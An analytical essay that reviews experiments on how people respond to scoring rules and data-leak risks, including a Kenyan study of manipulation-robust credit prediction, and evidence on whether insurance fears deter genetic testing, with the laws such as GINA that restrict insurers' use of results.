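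Economists call a gamble risky if its odds are known and ambiguous if they are not. Many people dislike ambiguity and will accept a worse bet if they know its odds. This dislike can't explain the drop here, because a lottery group given the same vague odds was no less willing than one given known odds.

Erlei and colleagues suggest instead that vague odds make people pessimistic, and that this adds to a dislike of having their trust betrayed. A participant might want to earn as much as possible on average but also dislike the prospect of a leak. If she knows the chance of a leak is 30%, she turns down the personalised basket only if that prospect bothers her at least as much as losing 6 coins, or 12 cents. If she thinks the chance is 40%, it need only bother her as much as losing 3 coins, and at 50% any dislike is enough. A mild dislike that changes few decisions at known odds could therefore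 change many when vague odds make people pessimistic.

A questionnaire at the end of the experiment gives this some support. Participants who had risked a leak said they would feel more betrayed by it than the lottery group would by a surcharge, and this feeling was about as strong with known odds as with vague ones. So the dislike was probably present even when the odds were known. But if vague odds made people pessimistic in general, the lottery group should also have become less willing to take the risk. The explanation holds only if people more readily expect the worst from a company holding their data than from a lottery, which is plausible but a further assumption.

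Each group had only about 100 members, and the gap between 56% and 42% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The gap between the two kinds of data could easily be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect moderate differences in how each group responded to vague odds. They also cite earlier work with contrary results. Acquisti and Grossklags found that people valued their personal information less when they were unsure who would receive it and why, and Sachs and Schnurr found that people preferred not to know the odds of a privacy violation when it would mean a loss.

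If the result holds up, it matters for predictors because almost nobody scored by a bank or an insurer knows the chance that a particular record will count. They have to guess it, often from rumours. People in this experiment were at least told truthfully that the chance was no higher than 50%, whereas a borrower who has heard a story about marriage counselling and credit limits has no such upper bound.

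Participants could also bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in a second round, which used a new shopping site and a new AI system. They bid before learning whether their data had leaked. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price, so it made sense to bid what the label was worth to them. The label could not be worth more than 15 coins, the whole gain from personalisation. Those who had turned down personalisation in the first round bid 13.6 coins on average, and those who had accepted it bid 17.7, although the theory predicted that this second group would bid less.

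Buying the label resembles paying a counsellor in cash, since both let people keep a benefit without the risk that comes with a record. Participants were willing to give up about as much for the label as the benefit was worth. In the second round, 80% of those with the label chose personalisation, compared with 43% of those without it, partly because people who were keener on personalisation bid more for the label.

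Erlei and colleagues also report that people who had suffered a leak in the first round had about six times the odds of choosing personalisation in the second. They suggest that people may get used to leaks or resign themselves to them. A simpler explanation is that these people were already inclined to choose personalisation, since only those who chose it in the first round could suffer a leak. The comparison does not adjust for that first choice, so the experiment leaves it unclear whether a bad experience deters people.

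### Paying people to change what their phones record

In both of these experiments the researchers fixed the penalty in advance, whatever the data contained, whereas a predictor's score depends on the details of the record. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya on how people respond to scoring rules of this kind.

The experiment was modelled on digital credit, in which a lender's app collects data on how people use their phones and a machine-learned rule turns the data into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Some customers already tried to influence their scores. People surveyed in Kenya and Tanzania listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving money in a mobile account. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm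 and took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts, app use and other activity, but not the content of messages. Each week the app offered a new challenge with a payment that depended on what the phone recorded. Average weekly payouts were close to the typical digital loan of $4.80.

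The researchers began with simple challenges that rewarded one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. On average, each additional cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 16. Other behaviours barely changed. For example, each additional cent per person called during working hours led people to call only half a person more on average. If people did not respond to the incentives, combined effects this large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

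Participants also changed behaviour they were not paid to change. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts as well, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. A bank that monitored only the behaviours in its scoring rule could easily miss changes like this.

Seeking help usually lowers a score, so the closest parallel is a challenge that deducted money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* describes one that started participants at 100 shillings and deducted 3 for each call they received during working hours. People responded less to such deductions than to rewards. They may be less willing to give something up than to do more of it, in which case findings about rewards would overstate how many people a penalty would deter.

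The design may also have weakened the deductions. Every participant was guaranteed at least 50 shillings, so in that example the deductions stopped after the seventeenth call. Someone who normally received 40 calls would have had to miss 24 of them before earning extra money. A lender's penalty can have a similar limit, since seeing a counsellor can't further hurt a customer whose application the lender would reject anyway.

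The tenth of people who found it easiest to change their behaviour could do so at least twice as easily as the tenth who found it hardest. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it slightly easier than others did. If the same is true of hiding a payment or a medical visit, a rule that penalises people for these records will do the most harm to those who are worst at hiding them.

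### Knowing the rule and guessing at it

In the last part of the Kenyan experiment, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app "guessed" that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income or above-average intelligence. They had fitted the scoring rules to data from weeks in which nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. Participants in the hidden condition were told only the characteristic. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders to calculate what they would earn. To keep the conditions separate, nobody received a hidden challenge about a characteristic after seeing its formula.

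Under the standard rule for income, participants earned about 0.6 cents for each call they made and lost 0.4 cents for each text they sent. People who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts a week than in weeks without incentives. People who had to guess it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, both of which would lower their pay. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is unsurprising because sending 100 fewer texts earned about 40 cents.

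Across all the challenges, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid more when participants knew the formula, compared with 38.5% when they had to guess. Random changes would have gone in that direction about half the time, so guessing may have been worse than ignoring the incentive, although many of the estimates are imprecise.

This bears on the requirement that people believe a record counts against them. Participants in the hidden condition knew that the app was scoring them and had money at stake, but they did not work out which behaviour to change. Customers who know only that a lender uses "alternative data" are in a similar position. Most of the avoidance caused by a hidden rule could therefore have little to do with what the rule penalises.

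The same problem has arisen in real programmes that use household characteristics to judge who is poor. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an early version of the Kenyan paper, describes a case from Indonesia. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census there led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to appear less wealthy. The families presumably kept their televisions, since owning one is easy to conceal from an interviewer.

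In Colombia, the government disclosed the eligibility formula for a welfare programme to local officials. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. According to anecdotes, families moved or hid their belongings and borrowed and lent children. These families already knew, or had learned from officials, which answers counted.

Lenders often keep scoring rules secret to stop people from changing their behaviour to get a better score, but customers and regulators increasingly want explanations. Björkegren and colleagues wanted a rule that would work even when everyone knew it. They used the simple challenges to estimate how easily people could change each behaviour. Then they chose the weights that would predict best after people responded to the rule, a response that standard methods ignore.

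In their model, the change in a behaviour equals the reward per unit divided by a cost estimated from the data. The cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent should produce about 29 more texts but only two more calls. Because texts are easy to change, the new rule for income reduced the deduction for each text sent from 0.4 cents to 0.1. The payment for calls fell only slightly, from 0.63 cents to 0.54.

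The researchers measured performance by the typical gap between what they paid people and what they would have paid had they known each person's true characteristic. Under the standard rule, the gap was $3.78 when the formula was hidden and $4.64, or 23% more, when participants knew it. Under the new rule, the gap was $4.13 when participants knew the formula, 9.3% more than under the hidden standard rule, so the new rule removed 59% of the loss from disclosure. When both rules were hidden, they performed about equally well.

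These gains are modest partly because phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income between participants. A rule that predicted income better could have lost more accuracy to manipulation, so anticipating manipulation would probably have improved it more.

The usual alternative to a manipulation-resistant rule is to retrain the model whenever people adapt. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly retraining can fail, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining produced a different rule, and after people responded to that one, retraining again brought back nearly the first. The rules were still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The manipulation-resistant rule had an error of about 7.

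If a lender applied this method to counselling records, it would probably reduce the penalty for counselling, since people can easily skip or hide it. Fewer people would then have a reason to do so. But the method would keep more weight on records that are hard to avoid, such as a hospital stay. It also assumes that the outcome it predicts stays the same when people change their behaviour. That is reasonable for texts, because sending fewer of them does not change anyone's income. Like the earlier models of gaming, the method therefore cannot count the extra defaults among borrowers who give up counselling.

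### Small stakes and no real illness

None of these experiments offered participants help they needed. In Toulouse a €3.60 saving stood in for the medical value of a test, and online the benefit of sharing data was 30 cents. A woman deciding whether to find out if she carries a variant linked to breast cancer has far more to gain, and she may fear the result more than she fears an insurer. Bardey and colleagues tried to capture some of that reluctance by using a sealed envelope instead of a coin toss, but not wanting to know the colour of a card is a weak substitute for fearing a medical result.

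The possible losses were also small. A student in Toulouse had €14.80 less after a bad result than after a good one, and a leak in the online experiment cost 60 cents. Multiplying every amount in the borrower's calculation by a thousand would not change his break-even chance, but people usually mind a gamble more when more is at stake, so someone who would readily risk 60 cents may refuse to risk $600. For this reason, the experiments probably understate how strongly people would react to a life insurer.

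The samples could bias the results either way. Economics students are practised at comparing a gamble with a guaranteed sum, and the online workers had to answer four questions about the rules correctly before they could take part. Both groups presumably respond more precisely to a penalty than most patients or borrowers would. The Kenyan participants had all agreed to let an app record how they used their phones, so the sample left out anyone too worried about such data to agree. A predictor seems most likely to deter those people.

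Real harms also come later and are harder to foresee than the one in the online experiment, where the leak led to one price increase of a known size within the same session. Erlei and colleagues expect stronger reactions when other people, and not just a pricing algorithm, can see the leaked data. But a harm that might come years later could worry people less than one that comes within the hour.

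Researchers can ask hypothetical questions about larger stakes than they can afford to pay out, but the answers may be badly wrong. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people how they would change their phone use for money, used the answers to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, and compared these estimates with their experimental measurements. The answers made sending texts look about 100 times harder to change than it was. They also made seven behaviours look about equally hard to change, when in the experiment the hardest was about 100 times as hard as the easiest. People should know their everyday phone habits far better than how they would react to an insurer's use of a genetic test.

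## What patients say and do when offered a genetic test

People can badly misjudge how they would react to an incentive, as the Kenyan participants did with their own texting, so researchers need to check what people say about genetic testing against what they do. In surveys, worry about insurance looks like a major obstacle to testing. In most records of actual offers, few patients are known to have refused for that reason, but in one Australian study refusals more than doubled after researchers began warning people about insurance.

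### Stated fears

Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues (2021), in *The persistent lack of knowledge and misunderstanding of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act …*, asked 421 US adults how likely they would be to decline a genetic test for fear that the results would affect their eligibility for a job or for health insurance. The average answer was 4.68 for employment and 4.94 for health insurance. If these questions used the same seven-point scale as the survey's question about knowledge of GINA, the midpoint is 4, and the average respondent leaned towards declining by less than one point. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.89 and 1.73, so many people leaned the other way.

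GINA forbids both uses these people were asked about. Only 16% of respondents thought they knew the law well, and 93% of those did not know that it excludes life, disability and long-term care insurance. Some of the reluctance may therefore come from a false belief about the law, although people may also doubt that employers and insurers obey it.

*Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (Muller, Gallacher and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 1,060 Australian adults. In it, 92% were willing to have a genetic test for a disease risk they could act on, and 86% said that possible discrimination would make them less willing. Being less willing is not the same as refusing, so someone who gave both answers could still take the test.

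In *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 367 people who had taken, or were eligible for, a test for a disease that appears in adulthood. Australian life insurers had agreed in 2019 not to use results for smaller policies, but 84% of respondents had never heard of this. Of the 54 who had heard of the agreement, 42 said it had no influence on their testing decision, five said it had a moderate influence and seven a significant one. Three-quarters of respondents did not know whether life insurers could legally use genetic results.

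Tiller and colleagues recruited largely through patient groups and professional newsletters, and 89% of their respondents had taken a test. Their results are therefore better evidence of what worries people who get tested than of how many people refuse. Some of these respondents may even have gone ahead partly out of ignorance.

Muller and colleagues interviewed 27 people, nearly all from the same survey, and gave priority to those who reported discrimination or said it had affected their decisions. The interviews cannot show how common deterrence is, but they show how one person's result can affect a whole family. One woman's brother avoided testing to protect his life insurance. A man and his sister discussed which of them should have the test, because neither wanted to go through it twice, although their geneticist wanted to test both. A father was reluctant for his children, aged 18 and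 20, to get tested yet because of the effect on their insurance.

One interviewee had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. He pointed out that without the test he could still have bought life insurance, but would have been more likely to get cancer. People who know they have the condition can have regular colonoscopies, which find growths early. Like the borrower who skips counselling, he would have seemed a lower risk to insurers even though his actual risk was higher.

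Other interviewees avoided insurers rather than tests. One never asked for a quote because she assumed that an insurer would see her diagnosis and refuse her. Another followed advice not to apply. They resemble the job seekers in Horowitz and colleagues' model, who do not apply when they expect to fail. They would not appear in insurers' records of rejected applications.

### Why 77% is not a refusal rate

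Cherny, Langas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 genetic counsellors who advise people with, or at risk of, inherited heart disease (*Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*). Of these, 93 (77%) had had at least one patient decline a test because of concerns about life insurance.

The figure counts counsellors rather than patients, and it includes any counsellor who has had even one such patient in their career. If 1% of patients decline over life insurance and each counsellor has seen 150 patients, the chance that a counsellor has met at least one who declined for that reason is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If each counsellor has seen 1,500 patients, a refusal rate of 0.1% gives the same result. Half of the counsellors had qualified in 2016 or earlier, so many had been practising for at least eight years when they answered in 2024.

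The survey shows that such refusals are familiar across the profession. In the United States, 83% of counsellors reported one, compared with 63% in the other countries combined. But only about 35% of eligible counsellors responded, and those who had seen patients have trouble with insurance may have been more likely to respond. A fifth of respondents also had a patient whom an insurer had refused because of a genetic result, so the fear has some basis.

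### What happened after a written warning

The best evidence that insurance deters people from testing comes from families with Lynch syndrome in the Australian state of Victoria. Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues (2009), in *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?*, studied people who had developed bowel cancer before age 45 and their relatives. When they found a faulty gene in a family, they offered its members free counselling and a test at a clinic.

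Until August 2003, their letters did not mention insurance. The researchers then realised that participants might have a legal duty to tell insurers what they learned from the study, so they changed the procedure. The new consent form said that health insurance and existing life policies were safe. But it warned that anyone the study notified of a genetic finding in the family would have to disclose it when applying for a new life, trauma or disability policy, and that this might affect the policy. It also let people opt out of being notified. Those who agreed to be notified read about insurance again in the notification letter.

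The table shows where people dropped out.

| | No mention of insurance (47 people) | Written warning (59 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opted out of the notification letter | Not an option | 11 |
| Declined a referral to the clinic | 6 | 11 |
| Accepted a referral but did not attend | 3 | 6 |
| Attended but did not want the result | 0 | 1 |
| Total who declined | 9 (19%) | 29 (49%) |

If the change had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. But the researchers added both a warning and an early opt-out. Excluding the 11 people who used the opt-out, 18 of 48 (38%) declined, which is still about double the original share, but chance could more easily explain the difference. Excluding them probably understates the warning's effect, since it appeared alongside the opt-out and presumably influenced some of the 11.

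The groups also differed in how many people had already had a colonoscopy (77% of the first group against 58% of the second), and those who had were much less likely to decline. After adjusting for this and other differences, Keogh and colleagues estimated that the warning multiplied the odds of declining by about four, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 12.5. The first group came from only 11 families and the second from 14. Relatives often discuss such decisions, so the 106 participants probably provide less independent evidence than 106 unrelated people would. Keogh and colleagues say the results are consistent with the warning having caused the fall in uptake, but that they cannot claim it did.

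People who declined were 56 years old on average, while those who obtained their results were 45. Younger adults are usually the ones buying new life insurance, so the age difference suggests that insurance was not the whole explanation. Older people may also have had less to gain from knowing their risk.

Keogh and colleagues cite evidence that regular screening cuts the risk of bowel cancer among healthy carriers by 56%. So the people who declined the test gave up information that could protect their health, while the students in Toulouse who left their envelopes sealed gave up only the chance to satisfy their curiosity.

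### Other recorded decisions

In the United States, the geneticist Robert Green told the New York Times that 94 people had walked away from a sequencing study, 23 of them over insurance (Peikoff 2014, *Fearing Punishment for Bad Genes*). In the MedSeq Project, a trial in which researchers sequenced patients' whole genomes and stored the results in their medical records, 25% of those who declined to join cited fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason (Green, Lautenbach and McGuire 2015, *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine*). The two sources probably describe the same people, since 23 of 94 is 24%.

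The 24% is a share of only those who declined. If as many people joined as declined, about 12% of all those invited would have refused over insurance, and if three times as many joined, about 6%. The volunteers also had less to gain than the Lynch syndrome families, because they were invited to a study of what sequencing might reveal, while the families were offered a test for a gene already known to run in them. Green and colleagues had taught the volunteers about GINA, and are unsure whether the refusals show that the law failed to reassure people or that informed consent worked as it should.

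Refusals over insurance were much rarer in *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer* (Martyn, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Doctors in Melbourne offered tests to 1,690 patients as part of their care, and 1,515 (90%) accepted. Of the 142 who declined, 74 gave reasons, and only eight of those mentioned insurance or finances. The most common reasons were a lack of interest in genetic testing (25 people) and being overwhelmed or busy with other concerns (18).

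Those eight people are 0.5% of everyone offered a test. The share would be 4.5% if everyone who declined without giving a reason had also been thinking of insurance, and 8.4% if all 142 refusals had been due to fear of insurers. The patients made their decisions between 2016 and 2018, before the insurers' agreement of 2019, so a life insurer could still have asked for their results. That agreement's protection therefore cannot explain why so few of them refused.

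*Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* (Theoryn, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a US study that invited more than 59,500 patients to fill in a questionnaire about cancer in their families. Of the 13,705 who did, 4,673 had a history that suggested a raised risk, and the researchers offered them a free cancer gene test. Only 1,474 (32%) completed it, although they could do it at home with a saliva sample.

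The researchers invited 174 people who had declined the test to an interview. Ten accepted, and their main concerns included insurance and privacy, but they may not be typical of those who declined. Nobody recorded why most of the other 3,199 eligible patients never completed the test. Some may have worried about insurers, and others may have meant to send off the kit but forgotten or put it off.

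The largest survey, Hall, McEwen and colleagues' *Concerns in a primary care population about genetic discrimination by insurers* (2005), covered 86,859 adults in the United States and Canada whom clinics were screening for haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. According to Relias Media's *Future insurability is an issue for genetic subjects*, about 40% of them, or roughly 35,000 people, agreed that genetic testing was "not a good idea" because of possible trouble with insurance. They were taking part in the screening all the same, and Hall, a professor of law, reported no sign that their concern had deterred them.

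However, the study could not have found much deterrence, because anyone put off entirely by insurance concerns would not have taken part. Wake Forest Baptist's *Study Finds Research Participants Concerned About Genetic Discrimination* (2005) quotes the research team's warning that people who had agreed to take part were likely to favour testing. The study shows that many people who fear discrimination get tested anyway, but it does not show how many others stayed away.

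### Why fears and refusals differ

The table compares the studies that recorded how many people turned down an offer.

| Study | People offered a test | Information about insurance | Did not get tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keogh and colleagues, before the change | Families with a known Lynch syndrome gene | None in the letters | 19% |
| Keogh and colleagues, after the change | The same kind of families | Written warning about new policies | 49% |
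| Martyn and colleagues | Patients with cancer or a suspected genetic disease | Counselling before the test | 10% |
| Theoryn and colleagues | Primary care patients with a personal or family history of cancer | Online answers about health insurance, no counselling | 68% |

These four rates come from people with different illnesses and different information, who had to make different amounts of effort, so they cannot be treated as measurements of the same fear. Each difference helps explain why surveys suggest more deterrence than most clinics see.

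Clinic records miss people who never come to a clinic. A Pew Charitable Trusts document on genetic discrimination describes a 2004 study of 470 people with a family history of bowel cancer. Nearly half rated their concern about discrimination as high, and they were significantly less likely than the others to consider even meeting a health professional to discuss a test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people at risk stay at home because they fear insurance discrimination, and nine of the 900 who come to the clinic refuse a test for the same reason. The clinic would record a refusal rate of 1%, although this fear had deterred almost 11% of the 1,000.

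Surveys have the opposite weakness, because asking people about declining a test over health insurance makes them think about health insurance, which a patient in a hospital may never do. Half of the counsellors surveyed by Cherny and colleagues said they sometimes failed to discuss life insurance because they forgot, and 31% because they ran out of time. Surveys may therefore resemble the second half of Keogh and colleagues' study, in which everyone received a warning shortly before deciding. If so, some of the gap between fears and refusals exists because most patients decide without anyone mentioning the risk.

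Telling people about their legal protections can also worry them. Green and colleagues surveyed 1,479 people online in 2014, and 79% were unfamiliar with GINA. After reading a description of the law, 30% became more concerned about discrimination, presumably because they had not known about the risk or about what the law leaves out.

Not warning patients would raise uptake, but they would then learn how the test affected their insurance only after getting a result they could not undo. The people in Victoria who declined after the warning may have made a better-informed decision than those who accepted before it. The warning met the fourth of the six conditions for deterrence, the belief that the record counts. Bank customers rarely get such an explicit statement about their records, so the jump from 19% to 49% is probably larger than a hidden scoring rule would cause.

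The usefulness of the result, which is B (the benefit of the help) in the borrower's calculation, also matters. In Melbourne, 99% of cancer patients offered a test for solid tumours accepted it, and they could hope that it would point to a better treatment. Uptake was only 63% among families whose children had hearing loss, perhaps because the parents already knew about the deafness and expected less from finding its genetic cause.

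Some people can get most of the benefit without the test. One participant in the study by Theoryn and colleagues had wanted to be tested but decided that the drawbacks were greater, and planned instead to assume the worst and ask for more frequent screening, especially for colon cancer. Patients who do this without carrying the gene will have screening they don't need. People without a known family history would find it harder to persuade a doctor to order extra screening, so they have more to lose by declining the test.

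People who are already ill have less reason to fear a genetic result, because an insurer can usually learn about the illness without it. Cherny and colleagues gave counsellors short descriptions of patients with and without signs of an inherited heart condition. For a healthy adult, 74% of counsellors said they would always or often discuss life insurance, compared with 39% for an adult who already had symptoms. Most of the patients in Melbourne had a disease or symptoms that doctors were trying to explain, whereas surveys about genetic discrimination typically involve healthy people imagining a future disease.

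Martyn and colleagues' low figure therefore cannot be applied to healthy people, nor the 49% in Victoria to cancer wards. Lenders that use help-seeking as a signal will probably see both types of case. Someone who has missed several loan payments resembles the patient with symptoms, because the lender can see the trouble without a counselling record. A borrower who seeks advice before missing a payment has more to fear from the record, since it may be the first sign of trouble the lender sees.

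### Refusing for now

People who refuse a genetic test may only be postponing it. Tiller, Otlowski and Lacaze (2017) noted in *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* that genetics professionals in Australia commonly advised clients to arrange life insurance before testing. This was sensible because a result did not affect an existing life policy, but it would lead some people who were about to take a test to delay it, and others might never come back.

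Theoryn and colleagues interviewed ten patients who had declined the test. Most were unsure whether they would refuse again, and three asked for the test after the researchers invited them to an interview. Those who changed their minds cited changes in their lives, such as getting life insurance. A fear about insurance that only delays the test does less harm than one that leads to permanent refusal, provided the patient remembers to return and does not fall ill in the meantime.

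Researchers also miss the effect of the fear when patients buy insurance before a test. Most records count a patient who spends three months arranging cover and then takes the test as an acceptance, or as a refusal if the study closes too soon. In Victoria, Keogh and colleagues checked whether the first group's longer time to obtain results explained the difference. When they counted only results received within four years of the start of each procedure, the estimated odds of declining were still 3.3 times as high after the warning, but a delay of less than four years could matter to a person at risk.

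Borrowers can hardly use the same remedy. Life insurance lasts for decades once an applicant has bought it, but a lender may review a credit limit every month, so a record of counselling never becomes harmless.

### Protecting hope

Some people would refuse a test even if nobody else could ever see the result. Huntington's disease is an inherited and fatal brain disorder, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. A test can show with near certainty whether a person will develop the disease, but no precaution prevents it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, although it costs little. Those who had not taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions about matters such as retirement as if they did not have the disease, while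 people who knew that they had it behaved quite differently.

The economists explain this with a model in which people enjoy expecting a good future and can to some extent choose what to believe. An untested person can go on believing that she is healthy, but she then plans for a long life she may not have, perhaps by saving too much or retiring too late. A test would improve her plans, but a bad result would end her hope. As her chance of having the disease rises, planning for good health becomes a more serious mistake, so in the model she becomes more likely to take the test. That matches the pattern Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found.

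Fear of insurers would produce much the same pattern, since someone with early symptoms has less left to hide from an insurer. A private test could separate the two explanations, because people who feared insurers would accept it and people who wanted to protect their hope would still refuse. The study in Victoria comes closest to this comparison. The 19% who declined before the warning turned down a free test without being prompted about insurance, so most of them probably had other reasons. The warning added no information about the disease, so the wish to keep hoping cannot easily explain the 30-percentage-point rise in refusals after it. That wish could explain why some of the 11 people opted out of the letter, however, because the new form asked them directly whether they wanted to hear about any genetic finding.

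The reasons people give for declining a test suggest mixed motives. According to Tiller, Otlowski and Lacaze, a later interview study by Keogh's group found that fear about insurance was a leading reason for refusal in families with Lynch syndrome. Among the US patients whom Theoryn and colleagues interviewed after they had declined, some also worried about the psychological burden of a result or doubted that it would be medically useful. In a Dutch study, *Genetic testing for Lynch syndrome*, untested relatives mentioned problems with life insurance and mortgages, but also said that they were happy with life as it was and had no physical complaints. They were younger than the tested relatives, the reverse of the pattern in Victoria, so age is not a reliable sign of why someone declines.

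The reasons patients give for refusing a genetic test may be unreliable. *What can we Learn from Patients' Ethical Thinking* describes two case studies, one on Huntington's disease and one on a form of muscular dystrophy, in which families thought that a relative who refused a test was avoiding a moral responsibility. Someone facing that disapproval may prefer to blame an insurance company than to admit to being afraid, which would make insurance look more important than it is. In a hospital, a patient who does not want to discuss money may just say that she isn't interested, which would have the opposite effect.

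The same work criticises research on Lynch syndrome in Australia for assuming that everybody would and should accept a test if insurance were not an obstacle. The criticism is partly fair, because nearly a fifth of the Victorian participants declined before anyone mentioned insurance. But it does not account for those who declined only after being warned about insurance.

The two motives can combine, which makes it hard to say what share of refusals each one causes. Suppose a woman values the medical benefit of a test at $1,500 and her dread of a bad result is equivalent to a loss of $1,200. She would take the test, because it leaves her $300 better off. Now suppose she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that the result will cost her $4,000 in higher premiums, an expected loss of $400. She declines, and could truthfully give either the dread or the insurance risk as her reason. Neither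 would have stopped her alone, so she would take the test if the law removed the insurance risk or a counsellor eased her dread enough.

A survey that asks people their main reason for refusing a genetic test can understate how many of them a change in insurance rules would affect. It can also overstate the number, since some people who blame insurance would still refuse because they fear the result.

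### Keeping the result off the record

Some patients who want a genetic test but fear having the result on record try to hide it. Robin Bennett, a genetic counsellor at the University of Washington, told Peikoff that some of her patients asked whether she could leave results out of their medical records. She said they did not realise that a result must be in the records for doctors to act on it, for example by operating to lower the risk of breast cancer. Patients who hide a result therefore lose much of the test's benefit.

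Some doctors help patients hide genetic information. Peikoff reports a study by Robert Klitzman, a bioethicist at Columbia University, in which 4.5% of 220 general internists (about ten) admitted to hiding or disguising it. The true share may be higher, because doctors have good reason not to admit this. Klitzman was unsure whether electronic records would make such information impossible to hide or would let doctors restrict access to parts of a file.

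A patient can also pay cash, so that no claim reaches a health insurer, or use an alias, so that the laboratory's report does not carry the patient's name. Reliable counts of either practice are hard to find because both depend on going unnoticed. Using an alias hides more but is also more dangerous, because if the patient later needs treatment, the doctor must either repeat the test under the real name or act on a report that seems to belong to someone else.

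Neither method removes a duty to answer an insurer's question. The Australian families had to disclose what they knew, whether or not it was on file. In the United States, a life insurance broker told Peikoff that an applicant who failed to mention a highly predictive marker for a disease such as Alzheimer's would be guilty "by omission". A patient who paid cash would still have to reveal the result or lie on the form. In the borrower's calculation, the duty to disclose raises H, the cost of hiding, and makes avoidance more likely.

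A borrower who pays a marriage counsellor in cash does not face that choice, because lenders don't normally ask about counselling. If hiding a visit is easier for borrowers than for patients, people who fear a credit model should be more likely to get help secretly, and less likely to go without it, than people who fear an insurer's questions about genes. Evidence from genetic testing may then be a poor guide to how often scoring models cause people to go without help, even if it is a good guide to how much people dislike having a record.

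When people must disclose any test result they know, the safest way to keep it private is not to learn it. One mother interviewed by Muller and colleagues told her children that she had taken a test but would not discuss the result, because knowing it would have implications for them. Peikoff's article describes a 33-year-old surgeon in training who has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for Cadasil, a fatal neurological disorder. He "kind of" wanted to know, but had decided against a test because he planned to apply for life and long-term care insurance. He and his wife were considering in vitro fertilisation, in which a clinic would discard any embryos with the gene without telling him whether it had found one. This would let him have children without the disease and still have no result to disclose.

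Steven Hersch, who directs a laboratory at a Massachusetts research institute, designed a clinical trial with a similar arrangement, which let people at risk of Huntington's disease take part without learning whether they had the gene. He told Peikoff that insurance fears played a big role. The design would suit people who want to preserve hope just as well.

Secret testing also distorts the uptake figures. In Victoria, 13 of the 47 people who received no warning got their results independently of the study, compared with five of the 59 who received one. There is no sign here that the warning drove people to test elsewhere, but anyone who wanted to keep a result from insurers would have had little reason to tell researchers about it. Keogh and colleagues did not follow up people who said no to the original letter, so anyone who refused and later paid for a private test counts as having declined.

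## What changed when laws restricted the use of genetic results

If fear of insurers keeps some people away from genetic tests, a law that stops insurers from using the results should bring some of them back. In the borrower's calculation, such a law lowers p, the person's estimate of the chance that a record will count, provided the person has heard of the law and trusts it. According to *The law of genetic privacy*, one purpose the US Congress stated in GINA is to allay people's concerns so that they can take advantage of genetic testing. There is little evidence that such laws increase testing. In the main US study, laws against disclosing results were associated with more testing. Laws against discrimination had no detectable effect, but the study could easily have missed a large one.

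### Where each law intervenes

Redisclosure laws control where a result can go, and anti-discrimination laws control what an insurer or employer may do with it. Informed-consent laws only set conditions for testing people and keeping their data. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, counted 17 US states with informed-consent laws and 27 that require a person's agreement before anyone discloses their genetic data. Five states define genetic information as the person's property, and one of them, Alaska, extends this to DNA samples.

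Under an anti-discrimination law, a nervous patient has to trust an insurer to ignore a genetic result in its files. A redisclosure law instead requires her consent before the insurer can see the result. But a life insurer may refuse to consider her application until she consents, unless another law forbids that.

GINA became law on 21 May 2008, after 13 years of debate. It forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, and restricts their collection of it. An employer may not request, require or buy genetic information about a worker, a job applicant or their relatives. Federal law had made it illegal since 1996 to deny someone group health insurance because of genetic information, so GINA strengthened an existing protection.

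GINA leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance, and it exempts any employer that has fewer than 15 workers. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, the military may also use genetic information in employment decisions. A soldier who loses a job this way can lose the health insurance that comes with it.

Accounts differ on how much genetic discrimination occurred before GINA. *The law of genetic privacy* describes the act as a response to discrimination that people feared but nobody had documented well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* reports some cases, and evidence that fear of discrimination was harming testing and research.

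Some states have gone further. According to the Florida Senate's bill summary *Genetic Information for Insurance Purposes* (2020), life and long-term care insurers in Florida may not refuse cover or set prices on the basis of genetic information, or consider a person's decisions or actions relating to genetic testing. This protects the act of seeking a test as well as the result, since an insurer could otherwise treat taking a test as a sign of risk.

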